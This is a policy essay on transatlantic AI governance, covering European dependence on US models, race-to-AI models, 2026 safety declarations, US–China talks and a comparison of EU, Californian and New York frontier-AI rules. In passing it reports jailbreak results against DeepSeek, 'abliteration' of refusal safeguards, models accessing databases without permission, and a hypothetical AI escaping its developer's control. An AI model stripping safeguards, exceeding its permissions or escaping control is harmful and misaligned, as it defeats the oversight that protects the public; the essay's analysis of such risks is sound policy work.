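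According to the Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026), some experts wanted a strategic break with American companies, but most European national governments were more cautious. They pointed to the lack of local alternatives and hesitated to discriminate against foreign firms.

### Would Washington exploit the dependence?

The case for joining an American-led system assumes that the United States would not use Europe's dependence against it, and there are some good reasons to think so. American developers want foreign revenue, and the administration wants market share. Cutting off one ally also warns every other customer, which is why Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* treats the June order as a blow to American AI exports. Customers who lose trust can turn to Chinese models. A government that considered these consequences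 would rarely cut off its allies on purpose.

Helberg cites Israel and the United Arab Emirates as proof that partners do well on American technology. He told the *Financial Times* that both "punch far above their weight", according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Their success shows that a partner can benefit while relations are good, but it is little evidence of what happens in a dispute. Leicht describes the Emirates' negotiations for American chips as an uphill battle in which they could not ask for much.

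Some of Helberg's own statements also weaken his case. At the Hudson Institute he warned that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash". When a journalist asked whether Trump's foreign policy was making it harder to bring allies into Pax Silica, he answered that tariffs were probably America's "biggest source of leverage". Since he sees how China can exploit dependence and openly values economic pressure on partners, he has to explain why the US would not use dependence on its AI as leverage too. The AI Action Plan also weakens his case, because its goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership*, leaves little room for strong allies.

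Washington could also harm Europe without meaning to exploit it. In Leicht's reading, officials issued the June order for domestic cybersecurity reasons, used export controls because those were the strongest tool available at short notice, and did not seriously consider the effects on allies. If he is right, showing Washington that it needs Europe's goodwill would not have prevented the order, because officials were not taking that goodwill into account.

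Written terms might help countries that join an American-led system. Chatham House, the London think tank, describes alignment with one superpower as "a bet", and advises countries that make it to get access guarantees, agree on when the supplier may suspend them, and keep an exit open. consensusdrift notes that neither Kratsios nor Helberg offers such assurances. No American government would promise to supply a country that turned hostile, so any guarantee would need a security exception. The guarantee's value would then depend largely on who decides that the exception applies and whether the ally gets a hearing first.

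### What independence costs, and what Europe uses meanwhile

The money and time required weaken the case for independence. Leicht estimates that a coalition of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier developer outside the United States. The largest item is $275–300 billion for roughly three million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to house them. Staff would cost about $65 billion. He budgets another $80 billion for keeping voters' support, for example through electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres. If things went well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch.

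*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* estimates that a serious attempt to catch up would cost around €800 billion over the first three years, according to Nič (2026) in *Evropa a špičková AI*. Per year, that is more than twice Leicht's estimate and roughly what private investors put into American AI in 2025. Leicht admits that his figure could be off by a lot, but even at that lower cost, he thinks no treasury would happily pay its share.

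Leicht expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the bill, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of his interview. The EU is planning "AI gigafactories", large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. When the first ones open in 2027 or 2028, the biggest foreign data centres could have about 50 times the capacity of a gigafactory, according to The Future Society's *Future-Proofing EU AI Gigafactories*. In late November 2026 an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). European data centres often need much longer than that just to get their permits.

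Even with $500 billion, Europe would still rely on American chips, and the US government might refuse to sell them to a rival project. To deter a refusal, Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold lithography machines and raw materials that American AI also needs. He calls this a highly risky bet because it would use up most of Europe's bargaining power on a single project.

A cheaper option is to stay a few months behind the frontier, as Mistral has tried to do. Leicht dismisses this. If Washington keeps tight control of the best models and those models matter enormously, second-best ones won't protect anyone. If Washington doesn't keep tight control, Europe can buy American models. But a cut-off could also be short or partial, and a model six months behind the frontier could then keep a hospital or a bank running. Leicht accepts that such models have some uses, including weakening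 American developers' bargaining position, and would encourage companies to build them as long as they don't become a grand public project.

Holding a few indispensable positions costs far less, but it has a poor record. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj argues that ASML has given the Netherlands almost no real leverage and has mostly attracted American pressure. The United States can always widen the dispute to security, finance or trade, where it is stronger. The threat to withhold ASML's machines is also limited in practice, because the factories that make Europe's chips need them.

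The essay proposes that allies pool what they hold: Dutch lithography, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. They would bargain for access together before spending hundreds of billions on their own model. If the coalition fell apart, they would learn before spending that money that the larger project would probably fail as well. This order seems sensible, but Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join a project that might put them at odds with Washington, and a bargaining coalition would face much the same problem.

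In the meantime, Europe could use models below the frontier, which the AI Office's experts called an imperfect substitute. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a European company can run its own copy that nobody abroad can switch off. ORF Middle East considers these models good enough for most business tasks, at a fraction of the price of American ones. They are much less suitable for defending a bank against attackers who have better models, and relying on them would fit poorly with the aim of staying ahead of China.

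Europe would therefore keep using American models for the most demanding work for years while it built alternatives. Leicht's own project would need them too, and he budgets $3 billion for foreign AI agents to help write its software in the first 18 months. If Europe confronted Washington early, it could lose the tools it needed to become independent.

### Where the two cases part

In practice the two camps want many of the same things. Both reject rebuilding the whole stack in Europe, want Europeans to have the best American models, and think Europe should make things that others cannot do without. Decode39's *America’s new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies* sums up Helberg's vision as each ally becoming an "indispensable node", which is close to what RAND recommends to Brussels. Brookings (2026) proposes a middle course it calls "managed interdependence", in which a country works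 out which layers of the stack it depends on, fixes what it can afford to fix and spreads the remaining risk among several suppliers.

The two cases differ on whether the United States will keep supplying its allies when its domestic politics favor restrictions. In normal times, commercial interest is enough to keep American models on sale in Europe. The dispute is about what happens during a cyber scare, an election or a tariff fight, when a president has something to gain from a restriction and allies have no vote. Helberg's essay assumes that trusted partners will keep that status. Leicht hopes that American companies with money at stake in Europe would win an exemption, but he isn't sure this administration would grant one. The independence plans would not rely on such an exemption.

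The one clear case so far supports the pessimists' concern about carelessness more than their concern about coercion. An order that restricted foreign access but spared allies would be good evidence for Leicht's view, especially if American companies had lobbied for the exemption. Until then, Europe has to decide how much to protect itself against losing access to American models, and the choice affects even projects that everyone supports. A new data centre in Spain or Finland could belong to an American developer that promises access in return, or to a European operator that can run another model if access is withdrawn.

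## The case against building AI governance on rivalry with China

Supporters of an American-led system and supporters of European independence disagree about how far to trust Washington, but both want democracies to stay ahead of China. Critics accept that this rivalry exists but think it is the wrong foundation for AI safety rules, because rules built on it would leave out China, the main competitor, and might make the competition more dangerous.

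An agreement between the United States and the EU would not bind the Chinese developers who publish their models' weights. European law covers Chinese models offered in the EU, but a criminal who already has a copy can remove its safeguards, and regulators can't stop its use by cutting off a supplier. If American and European models all refuse to help with a biological weapon, an attacker can use the most capable model that doesn't.

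China is also a potential victim of misuse. A pathogen that terrorists designed with AI would kill people in Shanghai as well as in Paris, and Chinese banks also run flawed software. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026 that their countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). Such a statement is easy for a leader to make, and while it is plausible when applied to terrorists and criminals, it doesn't show that Beijing would restrain its own hackers.

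A pact against a rival also depends on the rivalry lasting. Trump and Xi agreed in September to build a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", and were due to meet again in December. If Washington gave up chip controls in exchange for better terms of trade, a transatlantic pact based on containing China would lose much of its purpose, even though the danger from an engineered pathogen would not have changed.

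The critics' most fundamental objection is to racing itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that its benefits may be smaller than advocates think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. The paper disputes the view, held by many advocates, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by speeding up whatever the other does.

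### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the worry about safety into a simple mathematical model. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. The race works as follows:

1. Each team has a level of capability, which it cannot choose. The model draws it at random between zero and a maximum called μ. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race. When μ is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions.
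2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the risk of disaster is 30%.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

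Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the races anyway, and in those its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which is an expected loss of ε/*n*.

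Teams keep cutting safety as long as they gain more than they lose by it. They stop at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), and it rises with enmity because a team that fears a rival's victory will accept more danger to prevent it. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk is 50% at full enmity and zero at half that level. With five teams, it is 80% at full enmity and 60% at half.

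If the same two teams at full enmity learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%. In this version, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. Halving enmity therefore increases the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead.

In the model, an alliance that merges teams lowers *n*, which reduces the risk when nobody knows anyone's capability. But suppose, for illustration, that the United States and Europe merge, turning three teams into two, and that this raises enmity towards China from 0.5 to 0.75. With μ = 1, the risk stays at 33%, and any further rise in enmity leaves everyone worse off than without the merger. Europe also has so few frontier developers that merging with it would remove little competition.

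The size of the lead also matters in the model, which gives some support to those who want to stay well ahead of China. A leader that knows its rival is far behind can be careful without much risk of being overtaken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related argument in November, calling the lead of American AI labs the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

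### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Every team is equally hostile to every other, though the US would presumably mind a French victory less than a Chinese one. Teams choose their safety levels once and don't adjust them in response to events. They also know exactly how risky their choices are, which no real developer does.

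For misuse, a bigger gap in the race model is its assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A developer in third place can release an open model that helps someone make a weapon. The race model also leaves out regulators and treats enmity as a fixed feature of the teams, though enmity between governments partly reflects what they expect the winner to do. If a Chinese victory would end democratic self-government elsewhere, high enmity is reasonable, and advising governments to feel less of it won't help. The critics need to show that a Chinese lead would be less bad than a disaster, or that an agreement could make it so.

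Later research supports part of the argument. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* reports a 2026 experiment in which people playing a simplified AI race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A strategy of keeping China behind could make Chinese developers more reckless, although players in a game have far less at stake than governments.

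*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady rate. The danger to both firms grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. The firms race for ever if the danger is low enough and they are impatient enough, and neither has reason to race if the danger is high enough. Between these cases, racing and a slower pace are both stable, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. An agreement could do the most good in this middle range, because it could change those expectations without changing anyone's interests.

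In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let all frontier developers slow down together.

### The wider agreements of 2026

European leaders tried a broader approach in September with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing of frontier models before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI passed certain capability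 thresholds.

Leaders or ministers from 20 countries were on the 21 September list of signatories. Eight of the countries were EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not.

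Two Gulf monarchies and Kazakhstan signed the request for testing alongside Germany and Canada, which suggests that governments with very different political systems can at least agree to ask for it. The request placed no legal duty on the signatories, and the two countries with the most capable models did not sign. By signing, the United States would have endorsed mandatory testing, which its own system does not require.

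The next attempt was the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November and the Government of the Netherlands published the following day. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States, China and the European Commission did not sign. The American developers Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, as did France's Mistral and Germany's Black Forest Labs, but no Chinese developer did.

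The Paris signatories were more specific than the September group about what they would do. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to set up a shared public collection of them. Developers committed to disclose known risks and to have ways to shut down models they control. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers.

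Some of the declaration's commitments are weaker. Developers support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incident reporting. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That promise means more for Mistral, which has to follow the AI Act, than for an American company whose federal government sets few binding standards.

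The Paris signatories acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing the part of an open-weight model that makes it refuse harmful requests. But they made no specific commitment to stop it, and a shutdown switch is useless once someone else has the weights. Without China, the wider agreements have the same gap that critics find in a US–EU pact, because they don't yet cover the developers they were widened to include.

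Britain plans to try a forum that includes both powers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plan on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. It is still a proposal, and nobody has signed it. The G20 works by consensus, and a text that both Trump and Xi could accept would probably be much thinner than the Paris one.

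### What Washington and Beijing said they agreed

The US and China had meanwhile begun discussing AI without the Europeans. They held their first AI dialogue of this kind in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Including AI in the trade talks gave it senior attention, but a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt work on safety.

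Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments said they would set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, listed these together as the seventh of eight outcomes. The White House announced that the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua continued to call it AI.

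The channel could matter in a crisis, for example if an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked networks in the other country. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had explained which incidents would count or what each would have to tell the other. Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

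The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

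Bessent made the clearest claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

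Bessent added that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. If he is right, rivals can agree on narrow safety rules while competing, much as the critics hope. But the understanding concerns military use of AI, so it would not stop a terrorist from using a Chinese or American model. In the September dialogue, the two governments have so far committed only to talking.

### Why allies might still need to agree first

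Verification is the hardest problem for anyone who wants a deal with China. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but it can't show whether a laboratory has secretly trained a better model or whether a human approved a drone strike. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* thought the tools needed for verification did not yet exist. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

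Inspections could make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that teams in their model take greater risks when they discover they are nearly level, and also point out that secrecy makes it hard to build the trust an agreement needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, so waiting may make verification harder. Some useful cooperation needs no inspections, because each government can gain from a warning about an attack even if it distrusts the other. A promise to delay a powerful model does need them, because a government that kept it while its rival cheated could fall badly behind.

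Another reply is that China's government is part of the danger. Human Rights Watch documented in 2019 how police in Xinjiang used a large data system to flag people for investigation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations. Bessent has also spoken of Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Democracies have good reason not to give such a government details of unpatched software flaws, and any shared testing body would have to keep some findings from some of its members. These risks limit what democracies can share with China, but they are a weaker objection to a common rule against models that help amateurs make biological weapons.

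Democracies may also need a common position before they negotiate. If Europeans ask for mandatory testing and Americans for voluntary testing, Beijing can agree with whoever asks for less. The Europeans are also divided among themselves. Germany signed the September text but not the Paris one, while France signed in Paris but apparently not in September. Washington stayed out of both European-backed texts but settled on an incident channel with Beijing.

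China's Foreign Ministry holds that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form "exclusive blocs". Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, reported this position in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* in November, after the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. The newspaper argued that excluding China would raise costs and slow development. China has an obvious interest in this view, since its companies would gain from easier access to chips and foreign markets. The newspaper also cited the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, as reporting that many middle powers are joining every initiative instead of choosing sides. Consistent with that report, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration.

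Allies could reach an agreement among themselves first without making rivalry with China its purpose. A shared test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons would be just as useful if Chinese developers adopted it, and the allies could invite them to. Limits on selling chips to China would make no sense in an agreement that included China. Combining the two would give Beijing a reason to refuse the test as well, so the allies would do better to negotiate them separately.

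## How far American and European rules against catastrophic misuse match

The US and EU could more easily agree on a shared test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons if they already regulated misuse in much the same way, but whether they do is disputed. Optimists point out that the EU, California and New York now require similar things of the largest developers: a written safety policy, checks for the same few dangers, and prompt reports when something goes wrong. Sceptics answer that the companies wrote these policies first and lawmakers mostly required them to continue what they were already doing. They add that the US federal government, which would have to sign any agreement, has no such law.

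### The evidence on biological and cyber misuse

The International AI Safety Report, a research survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing to a common body of evidence. More than 30 countries backed the second edition, which came out on 3 February 2026 (Fattahi 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The EU backed it, but the United States did not.

The evidence on biology is worrying but indirect. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This does not show that the models would provide such help. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that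 Bengio and his co-authors remained very unsure how much the models add to real-world risk, since producing such weapons involves practical difficulties as well as knowledge.

Two studies show why they were unsure. The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 consists of questions about problems that come up in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access answered about 22% correctly in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts. The test did not measure whether AI helps people do laboratory work, which the research organisation Active Site later studied in a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on biology tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference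 that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and models have improved a lot since then.

Specialised AI tools, such as programs for designing proteins, add to the biological risk from chatbots. Fattahi reports that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. Neither the AI Act's rules on the most capable models nor California's law covers these specialised tools, because both apply only to general-purpose models.

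The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in attacks, and in 2025 AI agents placed in the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. But in February the safety report concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human help, according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

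That finding was soon out of date. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours, and Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected companies. But by November, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

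CAISI, the US testing body, has also published evidence on safeguards. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to sell American AI, so the comparison is worth repeating elsewhere, but the gap is very large.

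European and American officials can point to the same dangers, though the evidence is better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. American state law defines the biological danger broadly and the cyber danger quite narrowly.

### What the laws require

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act says little about how to do this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it was unclear what duties such as reducing systemic risks meant in practice, and the Code of Practice was meant to clarify them. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to developers of the most advanced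 models. Regulators assume that a company following the code complies with the Act, but a company that doesn't follow it must prove compliance by other means.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original lacked detail and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. New York's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and can enforce the act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating"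 in New York, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its offices out of the state.

| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Models | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | As in California |
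| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI without human oversight; loss of control | Close to California's |
| Testing | By the developer, usually with outside evaluators | By the developer, under its own published policy | Close to California's |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
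| Security of model weights | Protection suited to the attackers the developer expects | Developer publishes and follows its own practices | Close to California's |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws look similar in outline. Each requires the largest developers to write down how they will test for weapons and cyberattack risks, and lets the authorities punish a company that doesn't. A company could use one team and largely one document to comply with all three.

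The differences matter more for misuse than they appear to in the table. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the definition requires the model to act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the kind of misuse with the longest record, seems to fall outside it. Under the EU's code, which has no such condition, developers should also consider whether a model would make it easier for people to carry out sophisticated attacks.

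The rules on stolen weights have a similar gap. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but theft counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A Californian company would have no duty under SB 53 to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model if nobody was hurt. Signatories to the EU's code should report a serious security breach, including the loss of weights, within five days. The gap is odd because both sides are supposed to share an interest in keeping advanced models from hostile states.

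California is stricter in some other ways. Its largest developers must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only inside the company, normally every three months. The AI Act regulates products and applies mainly when a model reaches the European market. California also makes developers publish their safety policies, while under the EU code they send most of the detail to the AI Office. Both systems protect employees who report dangers.

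The American and European systems are not designed to share information with each other. SB 53 lets California's authorities pass incident reports to state bodies and the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign regulators. Developers can also redact their published documents to protect US national security. This is sensible when the full text would explain how to carry out an attack, but EU officials would see the same redacted version as the public unless the developer or the US government gave them more.

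European penalties are much larger. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California. A company can commit more than one violation, and the damage to its reputation might be much the same in both places, but only the European fine is large enough to affect a decision about releasing a major model.

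### Where a model crosses the line

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's, so some models have duties in Europe and none in California.

A company that trains a model with 3×10²⁵ operations, three times the European threshold, must notify the European Commission. It must also test the model and reduce its risks before offering it in the EU. The company can argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to need these rules, but it bears the burden of proof. In California the same model is at 30% of the threshold, so SB 53's rules on frontier models don't apply.

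A model trained with 2×10²⁶ operations is at twenty times the European threshold and twice the Californian one. In California, the developer's duties also depend on its revenue. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety policy and follow it. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained the same model would have to publish basic information about it, report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need to publish a safety policy, and SB 53's fines apply only to the larger developers. The EU would impose its full set of duties on both companies, though the code lets small ones comply more simply in some respects.

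Computation used in later training also counts. If a developer uses 8×10²⁵ operations for a model's original training and another 3×10²⁵ to improve its reasoning, the total is 1.1×10²⁶, and the model becomes a frontier model in California. The original training alone put it well above the European threshold.

How much this gap matters depends on which models are dangerous. The leading models are probably above both thresholds, so both laws cover the companies that worry governments most. But training becomes more efficient every year, so reaching a given level of skill takes less computation, and a model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations may soon do what only the best models could do before. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and require new legislation.

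California's law also provides a way to narrow the gap. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account thresholds in international standards and federal law. It could recommend a lower threshold, but only the legislature can adopt one.

### Who signed the European code

The code is a useful test of what companies will accept because signing it was voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed all of it. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France, and Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany.

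Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", Euronews reported. Meta must still follow the AI Act and show its compliance another way. No Chinese company was among the first signatories, according to TechInformed, which limits what anyone can learn from the code about the open models that criminals might prefer.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's AI code. The company said it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the AI Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It objected to the copyright rules in particular. This is some of the best evidence that preventing misuse is common ground, because a company that publicly criticized much of the European system still accepted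 the part about catastrophic risk.

The US government was less accommodating and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Signing was voluntary, but the accusation has some merit because companies that declined could expect closer scrutiny. The accusation also shows that Washington can object to a European safety rule even when the companies it covers have agreed to follow it.

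### The federal side

Federal testing rests on agreements with developers. The first, signed by OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave the body now called CAISI access to major new models before and after their release. In September 2025 both companies described weaknesses that CAISI and its British counterpart had found in their systems, and said they had used the findings to improve their safeguards. But no federal law on frontier AI sets a threshold for testing, a deadline for incident reports or a fine.

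In the United States, practice may be stricter than the law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in early December 2026 the White House's "SI Force" (SI stands for super intelligence) gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The EU's code also normally expects outside evaluators, so the two sides are moving the same way on this point. Hashim and his co-authors think a licensing system for models would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A later president could drop that approach without asking Congress.

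Members of Congress have proposed three serious bills to make some of this permanent. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block a dangerous one.

- **FRONTIER Act.** The original July version set requirements by the size of the developer, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version relies on independent organisations to check developers' work. It has no binding federal safety standards.
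- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill also relies on independent checkers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

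Two of these would go further than the AI Act. A developer in the EU sends the AI Office a report on a model's risks but doesn't need the Commission's permission to release it. Under MONITOR, it would need approval first. The SAFE AI draft would also let CAISI limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities, a power with no real equivalent in European law. Although the idea would have sounded absurd in early 2025, the United States could end up with tougher rules on catastrophic misuse than Europe.

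None of the bills is law. Only SAFE AI has formal support from both parties, and its one Republican backer is Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. For now, European negotiators looking for an American law to match the AI Act have only state laws to work with.

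### DNA screening as a test

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good test of whether governments can act together on misuse. Companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. Careful suppliers first compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, including an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed, so it avoids the main weakness of rules for AI developers. It also costs far less than testing frontier models, and hardly anyone argues that people should be able to buy dangerous DNA anonymously.

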